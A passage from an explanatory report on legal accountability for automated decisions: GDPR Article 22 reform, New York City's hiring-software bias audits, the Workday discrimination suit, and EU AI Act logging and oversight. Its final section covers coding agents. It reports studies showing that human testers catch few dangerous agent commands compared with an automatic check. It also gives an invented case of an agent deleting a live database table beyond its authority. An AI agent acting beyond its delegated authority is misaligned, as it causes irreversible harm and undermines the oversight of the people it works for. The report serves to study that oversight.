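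| EU Court of Justice, SCHUFA | Lenders do not draw strongly on the score | Refusals by score band; decisions made without the score; reasons for departing from it |
| EU Court of Justice, Dun & Bradstreet | The person can understand which data counted and how | Data and score on the day; version of the formula; explanation sent; full calculation for a court or authority |
| UK Act | A person was meaningfully involved | When the review took place; the reviewer's role and powers; what the profile contributed; what else the reviewer considered |
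| California's rules | The reviewer understood the output, analysed it with other information and could change the decision | Results of training tests; files opened and notes; written authority; examples of changed decisions |

Written authority is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to produce, and the weakest. A job description may allow an officer to reverse any refusal while her manager questions every reversal she makes. Past reversals, and what happened to the officers who made them, are better evidence that officers can use this power. A Californian business could also meet the training condition with an attendance list, but asking reviewers to explain a few sample scores would show whether they understood the scores.

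### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would list when solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. A lender could then argue that automation was necessary for its loan contracts even though its staff could have reviewed the applications themselves.

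*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the change, reports that the amendments to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from member states' first compromise draft, dated 20 February 2026. The Cypriot presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU legislation, presented a further revision on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A compromise draft is not binding, and the Council and the European Parliament must agree on the same text before any change to Article 22 can become law.

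## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the council passed in 2021, has required bias audits of hiring software since 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. A company in the EU can avoid the rules on automated decisions by showing that a person decided, and a similar claim can exempt a New York City employer from the audit.

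### What the law requires

The law applies to software that an employer or employment agency uses to screen candidates for jobs, or employees for promotion, within the city. The New York City Administrative Code (2021) calls such software an "automated employment decision tool". Software counts only if it produces a score, classification or recommendation that the employer or agency uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

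*§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the Rules of the City of New York, also requires that the computer work out at least some of the inputs and their importance by itself. A model that has learned from past hires how to rank applicants can therefore be covered, but a manager's rule that rejects everyone without a nursing licence is not covered, even if it rejects thousands of applications that nobody reads.

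Employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences between sexes and between racial or ethnic groups. They must post a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates that they use the tool. An auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if during the audit they have a job with the employer or the vendor or a financial interest in either.

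DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the notice tells candidates they may ask for a different selection process. But *Null Compliance* points out that the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance for a disabled applicant. Other candidates who object to the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

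Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. It sets no limit on how large a difference between groups may be. An employer whose audit finds a large difference still complies with the law by publishing it, although other discrimination laws apply.

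### Calculating an impact ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and after the software assesses them, 40 men and 28 women get an interview. The selection rates are 40 and 28 per cent. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 28/40 = 0.70.

US employers and regulators often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that compares this ratio with 0.8. A lower ratio may indicate discrimination and warrants further investigation. But with 200 applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.47 to 1.04, so the difference could be due to chance. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women had applied and each group's selection rate had been unchanged, the interval would be about 0.62 to 0.79, entirely below the threshold.

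The auditor also has to compare combinations of sex and race, because separate ratios for sex and race can miss a difference. Suppose 50 people from each of four groups apply, and the employer selects 20 white men, 10 Black men, 10 white women and 20 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white applicants. But the employer selects Black men and white women at half the rate of white men and Black women.

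If a tool produces scores, the auditor can compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above it. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82, which looks acceptable. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

### What the ratio leaves out

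An impact ratio does not measure whether the software finds good candidates. A lottery among a large group of applicants would produce ratios close to 1.00, but it would not select better candidates. The required audit also leaves out age and disability, so software that rejected everyone over 50 could still get perfect ratios for sex and race.

An auditor also cannot tell from the ratio whether a recruiter exercised any judgement. The recruiter in the example may have accepted the software's 40 men and 28 women without opening a file. Alternatively, the software may have recommended 40 men and 20 women, and the recruiter may have added eight women after reading their applications. The ratio is 0.70 in both cases. To distinguish them, an auditor needs the software's original recommendations and a record of what the recruiter opened and changed.

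*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if the published results disclose the exclusion. Two careful auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

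### How human involvement can remove the audit duty

The rules also define when software "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. It does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision. An employer that does none of these things does not need an audit.

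Suppose two employers use the same software. The first gives its score a weight of 40 per cent, experience 35 per cent and education 25 per cent. The second gives experience 40 per cent and the score 35 per cent, and never lets the score overrule a recruiter. The law requires an audit only for the first. But if nearly all the second employer's applicants have similar experience, the score may largely determine who gets an interview. An auditor could check this by ranking the applicants again without the score and counting how many interviews would go to different people. But the second employer decides for itself whether the law applies, so it may never hire an auditor who could run that test.

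In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software, described a loophole that lets companies escape the law if they can claim "some human involvement". That is slightly too broad, because the law still applies when a recruiter is involved if the software's score carries the most weight. A recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it is also relying on the output alone, whatever the company's policy says. But candidates cannot see the weights or watch the recruiter, so they cannot challenge the employer's claim.

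Before the city adopted the rules, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2023) argued in testimony that the law already fell far short of comprehensive protection and that the draft rules would "stymie" it further.

### Missing and pooled data

Even a willing employer may lack the data for a reliable audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements, the coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data among the law's practical problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing company that sells software for these audits, but the problems they describe are real.

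Applicants may not state their sex or race, and the auditor's ratio leaves out those who don't. Suppose that, in addition to the 200 people in the first example, another 100 men and 100 women applied but left the question about sex blank. If the employer selected 20 of those men and 32 of those women, the true ratio for all 400 applicants is 1.00. If it selected 40 of the men and 10 of the women, the true ratio is 0.48. The auditor would calculate 0.70 in both cases.

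Small employers may also have too few applicants for a useful result. According to National Law Review, the final rules let an employer rely in some circumstances on other employers' data or on test data. *Null Compliance* says that employers using the same vendor's model may pool their data if each contributes its own. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it can hide what happens at one employer from candidates who read the audit. If the employer with the 0.70 ratio pools its data with a larger one that selected 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the combined rates are 40 per cent for men and 38.9 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.97.

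Employers also object that they are held responsible for software they cannot inspect. Most lease it from a vendor, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the model's workings. The city chose to regulate employers because many vendors are based outside its jurisdiction.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

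For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a dedicated applicant might. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices.

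These figures do not give a rate of non-compliance, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have hidden the report on an obscure page, or broken the law by withholding it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, the 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance, but if 200 did, compliance would be 9 per cent.

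Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software in the city is fair, because employers with poor results have good reason not to publish them. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fine. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

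### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement ineffective in a December 2025 report. Timko and Schmidt describe the report's methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary from a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits. The state auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits.

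According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the test calls about hiring software never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Columbia News Service had reported in September 2024 that the department had received no complaints about the law, but a complaint count means little if callers cannot get through. Applicants also have little reason to call if they don't know software rejected them.

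The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The state auditors repeated its review, much as a financial auditor repeats a clerk's invoice match, and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department had detected about 6 per cent of them. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

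The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it mainly investigated complaints because its resources were limited. Its claim about compliance is unconvincing because it rarely looked for violations and most test complaints were misdirected. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, more technical advice and demonstrations of hiring tools. But it refused to research why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified.

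### What changed in 2026

The department now has more capacity to investigate. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff. The department also has a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, but most of the recent initiatives that WilmerHale lists concern consumers, such as rules on personalised prices and subscriptions. Extra staff could improve the department's reviews of published audits, but the rules would still let employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit.

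Since 1 January 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI in an employment decision has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York City's Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure and publish such an effect.

In 2025 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", the American term for indirect discrimination. Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, still bans such discrimination, as Chang explains in *Algorithm as Agent*. Because federal agencies have pulled back, private lawsuits have become a more important way to enforce the ban.

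### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent of these lawsuits is against Workday, a vendor of applicant-screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in a federal court in California.

The discrimination laws apply to an employer and to "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that this wording covers Workday when an employer hands it part of the screening, making Workday liable for discrimination in that work. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024, partly because it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was allegedly discriminatory, according to Proskauer (2024).

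Before ruling on the second version, the judge asked both sides whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected every graduate of a historically Black college, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. If the law did not reach vendors and the employers did not know about the filter, there might be an accountability gap.

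In July 2024 she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the agent theory. She reasoned that, as Mobley described it, Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Mobley alleged that he received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Like the 1.2 seconds in the Cigna case, this suggests that nobody read the file. It does not establish that AI rejected him, since a simple rule set by the employer could have been just as fast. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, notes that the cause of the rejection has yet to be tested in discovery.

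In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. This was a preliminary step with a low standard of proof (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). According to Chang, Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. If Workday wins on this point, the age claim could fail even if the software did disadvantage older people.

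On 22 June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the latest complaint. One surviving claim, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), is that the software uses gaps in employment, which can result from illness, as a proxy for disability. She also allowed claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* says she did so because the complaint alleges that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

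### Vendor or employer?

Workday denies the claims. It told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that they look only at job qualifications, and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

That last statement could also help the plaintiffs. Under the common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control. One objection to the agent theory is that employers cannot control software whose decision rules they cannot see. Chang, who supports the theory, replies that a right to control is enough, even if it is rarely used. Employers can switch off or reconfigure features, audit the outputs, override individual results or end the contract. The more control Workday attributes to its customers, the weaker this objection becomes. Workday's better defence is that employers never delegated the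 decision, because their recruiters made it.

That may be true of some rejections and not others. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants. Its own licence requirement excludes 300, the vendor's model gives 500 a low score and nobody opens their files, and recruiters turn down the other 200 after reading their applications. The vendor can argue strongly that it is not responsible for the first 300, and the plaintiffs have their best case on the 500. For the remaining 200, the vendor's responsibility depends on how much the score influenced the recruiters.

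Neither the vendor nor the employer can sort the rejections this way alone. The vendor has the model and its test results, while the employer knows which settings it chose and what its recruiters did. In the Workday case, the court has already ruled on how much of Workday's bias testing and applicant data the plaintiffs may see, according to Duane Morris. Mobley did not sue the employers, so his lawyers may have to obtain the recruiters' records from them as non-parties.

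## Records and human oversight under the EU AI Act

Mobley's lawyers need a lawsuit to get evidence about his rejections. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires both the vendor and the user of a "high-risk" system to create and keep some records from the start. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027.

Suppose the bank that refused the plumber's van loan is in the EU and buys a new tool that scores applicants' creditworthiness. Under the Act's definitions, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). The tool is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

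The bank can become the provider if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, would then require the software company to give the bank technical documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the tool.

New York City employers can avoid a bias audit by giving the software's score less weight than another criterion. Avoiding the AI Act's high-risk rules this way is harder. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) classify hiring software by its actual influence on the decision. A system can be high-risk even if a person formally decides.

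### What the tool has to record

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. For the plumber's application, a sensible log would contain the tool's input data, the model version, the score and the time.

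The Act does not list these items for credit scoring. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match, because two people normally have to confirm it before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for loans, so a log without the loan officer's name may still comply with Article 12.

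*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor handovers. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes between a person and the system, when oversight takes place and who owns the final decision. These records would help an auditor, but it is unclear whether the law requires them. A provider can point out that the Act requires the reviewer's identity only in biometric cases. The bank could reply that Article 12 logs must support its monitoring, which is hard if they don't show when officers overrule the tool.

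Providers must keep the logs "when under their control", according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the relevant provisions. Article 19 requires them to do so for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, again only for logs they control. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the bank may not control any of the logs, so its contract should give it access to them.

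Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. A loan applicant who learns in the eighth month that the software misread her income may find that the log no longer exists. Banks may have to keep logs for longer, because the logs are part of the documentation that financial services law requires. Employers that use hiring software have no such rule. Providers, by contrast, must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. After three years, an inspector could therefore still learn how the override was meant to work, but might have no logs showing whether anyone had used it.

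### Making oversight possible and exercising it

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the tool so that people can "effectively" oversee it. The bank's overseers must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its scores, disregard or reverse them, and stop it safely. The tool must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider can build oversight measures into the tool or specify measures for the bank to carry out.

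Article 14 requires human oversight to match an AI system's risks and level of autonomy. It does not require a person to check each loan decision, so the Act allows AI to make these decisions under human supervision, although Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation may prohibit this.

An inspector can test the provider's part without visiting the bank. She can enter an invented application with irregular income, check that the screen shows the income figure the tool used, then reverse the score and confirm that the refusal is not sent. If all this works, the plumber's loan officer could have corrected the mistake, but the test does not show whether he looked for one.

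That evidence has to come from the bank. Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support plausibly includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. The Omnibus relaxed the general duty to train staff in AI, so companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, but it left the stricter duty for overseers unchanged.

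The bank must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If these require officers to compare the income figure with the applicant's bank statements and write down a reason, the bank has to organise its work accordingly, but if they only recommend "review by a trained person", it has much more freedom. A provider competing for customers has a reason to choose the looser wording, because a tool that needs little staff time is easier to sell.

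*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal (2022)* criticised the draft law for not emphasising the overseers' own responsibilities. The final Act is clearer about whom a deployer must appoint, but still doesn't describe what an overseer should do with a file.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission-run discussion platform, warns that six months after a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, the hospital may be unable to show what the clinician saw or which model version produced the recommendation.

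Deployers may not realise that they need this evidence. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who prepares companies for the Act reports that many treat compliance as "the vendor's job". The consultant is giving an impression from client work and doesn't estimate how common the mistake is. It is an easy mistake to make, though, because the Act's longest technical requirements apply to providers.

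### The impact assessment and the explanation

Article 27 requires the bank to assess how the tool will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies and to private deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance, but not to most private employers that use hiring software. The bank has to describe how it will use the tool, whom this could harm and how, who will oversee the tool, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It reports the results to the regulator. The Omnibus lets the bank reuse parts of the privacy assessment that data protection law already requires.

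An inspector can use this assessment as a standard for checking the bank's practice, but not as evidence about a particular refusal, because the bank writes it before any customer has applied. Suppose the bank writes that an officer will spend ten minutes on every proposed refusal, and the logs later show that three officers together confirm 300 refusals a day. At ten minutes each, that would take 50 hours a day, or almost 17 hours per officer, so either the plan was wrong or the officers are not following it.

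The bank must tell the plumber that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. If the refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 of the Act entitles her to an explanation of the tool's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right covers decisions that the bank takes "on the basis of" the tool's output, so she keeps it even if a loan officer was involved. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

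*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. The plumber would need to know which monthly income the tool used to show that it was wrong.

The bank can take the score and the income figure from a good log, but if the officer considered anything else and didn't write it down, the bank may be unable to explain his part of the decision. Article 86 therefore gives the bank a practical reason to record officers' reasons, though the Act does not clearly require it to.

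### What an inspector could request

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin will supervise AI in regulated financial services, according to Legal 500. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the provider or the bank if necessary.

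| Subject | From the provider | From the bank | No clear duty to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Description of what the tool records; logs it controls | Logs it controls | Which documents the officer opened, and for how long |
| Human oversight | Design of the override and stop functions; instructions for use | Overseers' names, training and authority | The officer's reasons for accepting or changing a score |
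| Performance | Technical documentation; test results; monitoring plan | Monitoring records; reports of serious incidents | Share of wrong scores that officers catch |
| Effects on applicants | Analysis of risks to people's rights | Impact assessment; notices to applicants | What the officer would have decided without the score |

The last column contains the kind of evidence that decided or drove earlier disputes. ProPublica's reporting on Cigna relied on how many seconds doctors spent on each denial, and Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its staff had done. A European bank that kept only the records in the middle columns might be unable to show this either.

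A court could still read such duties into the Act's general wording. A bank that never measures whether officers catch wrong scores will find it hard to argue that it monitors the tool or that its overseers are competent. However, a bank that follows financial rules on internal governance is treated as meeting the Act's monitoring duty. An inspector may therefore have to look for the evidence in the bank's ordinary risk reports, which may cover losses on loans it granted but not people it wrongly refused.

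### The provider assesses its own tool

Before selling the tool, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the tool meets the Act's requirements, including those on logging and oversight. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, and registers the tool in an EU database.

Providers of credit scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves, as do providers of hiring, benefits and insurance systems. The provider checks its quality management system (the procedures by which it develops, tests and monitors its products), compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve notified bodies, the outside assessors. Even their providers can choose internal assessment if they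 fully apply the relevant European standards.

One reason for this is a shortage of qualified outside assessors. Law firm William Fry's commentary *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission justified delaying the high-risk rules partly by the need for notified bodies with credible AI expertise. If every scoring tool had to wait for a notified body, providers might postpone updates that correct errors. The provider also knows its tool best, and it faces fines if its declaration is false.

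The objection is that the provider assesses its own product and loses sales if the product fails. Regulators can inspect a scoring tool later, but by then thousands of people may have been refused because of it. Some requirements are also vague, and the provider decides whether its product meets them. If it decides that an override button is enough for people to "effectively" oversee its tool, nobody outside the company has to agree before the tool goes on sale.

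Self-assessment is easier to defend for facts that an inspector can verify later, such as whether the tool logs its model version. It is a poor way to establish that oversight is effective, because that requires testing whether real overseers notice wrong scores. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other uses in Annex III. But an outside assessor would examine only the tool, and could not establish whether the bank's officers read their files.

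A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but a change it planned in the first assessment does not count. A provider that planned to retrain its model every month could therefore release twelve new versions a year under a single assessment. An inspector should compare the changes the provider made with those it had planned, and ask for test results for each version.

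### Standards and certificates

European standards are meant to make the Act's general requirements more precise. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, has drafted prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers how AI systems record events. Once the EU publishes a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

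The standards were late, which was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. They are also meant for providers. A finished standard on human oversight could specify what a scoring tool must show a loan officer, but a bank could use a tool that meets the standard and still give the officer no time to look. The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, so they do not address this problem either. Further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers are to follow. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

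Companies can already obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To pass, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct weaknesses. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors.

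A certificate is reasonable evidence that the company had such a management system when the auditors visited, but not that the bank treated the plumber correctly. Auditors who check 20 loan files for an officer's approval can confirm that an officer signed off, but this does not show whether the refusals were right. Even if they decided all 20 cases again, the sample would be too small to rule out an error rate of 5 per cent.

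The certificate may also belong to the wrong company or department. A certificate for the provider's software development contains no information about the bank's loan officers. The certificate also does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people outside the organisation. The European committee has therefore drafted a separate standard for providers' quality management, prEN 18286.

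### When the duties apply

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to National Law Review. It moved the start of the high-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, reports no further change and advises companies not to expect one.

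It is harder to say when the right to an explanation takes effect. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its start, and the Omnibus did not postpone that part of the Act. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Omnibus does not resolve this conflict. If the plumber asked for an explanation now, the bank could argue that its tool is not yet legally high-risk, and she could reply that the legislators postponed other articles but not this one.

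Some tools may be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. The Act covers a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If the provider lawfully sells its scoring tool to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the same tool to 50 more banks in 2028 without a conformity assessment. The exemption's wording covers the whole Act, so those banks could argue that they don't owe applicants an explanation under Article 86 either. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

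It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change of design. A provider that relies on the exemption should therefore keep proof of the first sale and a full history of later versions. Without them, an inspector in 2029 could not tell whether the tool that scores the bank's customers is still the one on sale in 2027.

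## Software agents and the records they leave

Coding agents are AI agents that edit programs and run commands on a company's computers. They can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and some, such as deleting a database, are hard to undo. Writing software is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so companies mostly decide for themselves what their coding agents record.

### From approving each action to watching

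Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file, unless they had switched this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

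Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and monitor the agent, stepping in when necessary. The figures are consistent with this, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

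Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build on its models. It estimates that 73 per cent of these agents' tool calls (single uses of a software tool) had a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and staff who checked them found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds. However, customers may review an agent's work later in their own systems, where Anthropic cannot see the review. The data cover only Anthropic's models, from late 2025 to early 2026, and Anthropic benefits if customers trust agents to work alone.

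### How well people check commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, does not show how carefully users check. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they appear to read some requests.

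To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automatic check that uses an AI model to block dangerous actions. The following breakdown is derived from Anthropic's published totals.

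| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89 per cent. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have caught 943 dangerous ones, only six more than the automatic check alone. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

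The testers had no project of their own to protect, and an engineer working on a live system may be more careful. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

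Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use).

These changes make the word "approved" in a log even harder to interpret. A person may have clicked to approve the command, the automatic check may have allowed it, or a standing rule the user wrote months earlier may have covered it. An auditor needs to know which of these happened. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

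### A record of one action

In an invented example, an engineer at an online shop tells a coding agent to "clear out the old test data". The agent deletes a table called "orders_old" from the live database, and a week later the finance team cannot process refunds. A usable record of the deletion would contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | The engineer let the agent delete tables in the test database until 6 p.m. |
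| Instruction | "Clear out the old test data", 3.20 p.m. |
| Inputs | List of tables; a note that describes "orders_old" as unused |
| Version | Model, standing instructions and settings in use |
| Tool call and result | The exact command, the address of the live database, "48,210 rows deleted" |
| Rule applied | "A person must approve every deletion", version 12 |
| Approver | The engineer, 3.42 p.m., four seconds after the request |
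| What the approver saw | "Run cleanup script?", without the script's contents |
| Protection | A signature, and a link to the previous entry |

The first and fifth entries together show that the agent exceeded its authority, because it was allowed to delete tables only in the test database. Without the eighth entry, the log would suggest that the engineer knowingly approved the deletion of live data. That entry shows that she could not have noticed the mistake from the request unless she opened the script. COSO's list of prompt, configuration and model version would cover only a small part of this record.

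Reconstructing events is harder when one agent passes work to another. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that an agent should never pass on more authority than it has, and that every action should be traceable to the original delegation. They warn that an ordinary log can contain every call and still not show which calls belonged to which delegation. They report no test results, but their proposal addresses the same problem that arose with the manufacturer's shared service accounts.

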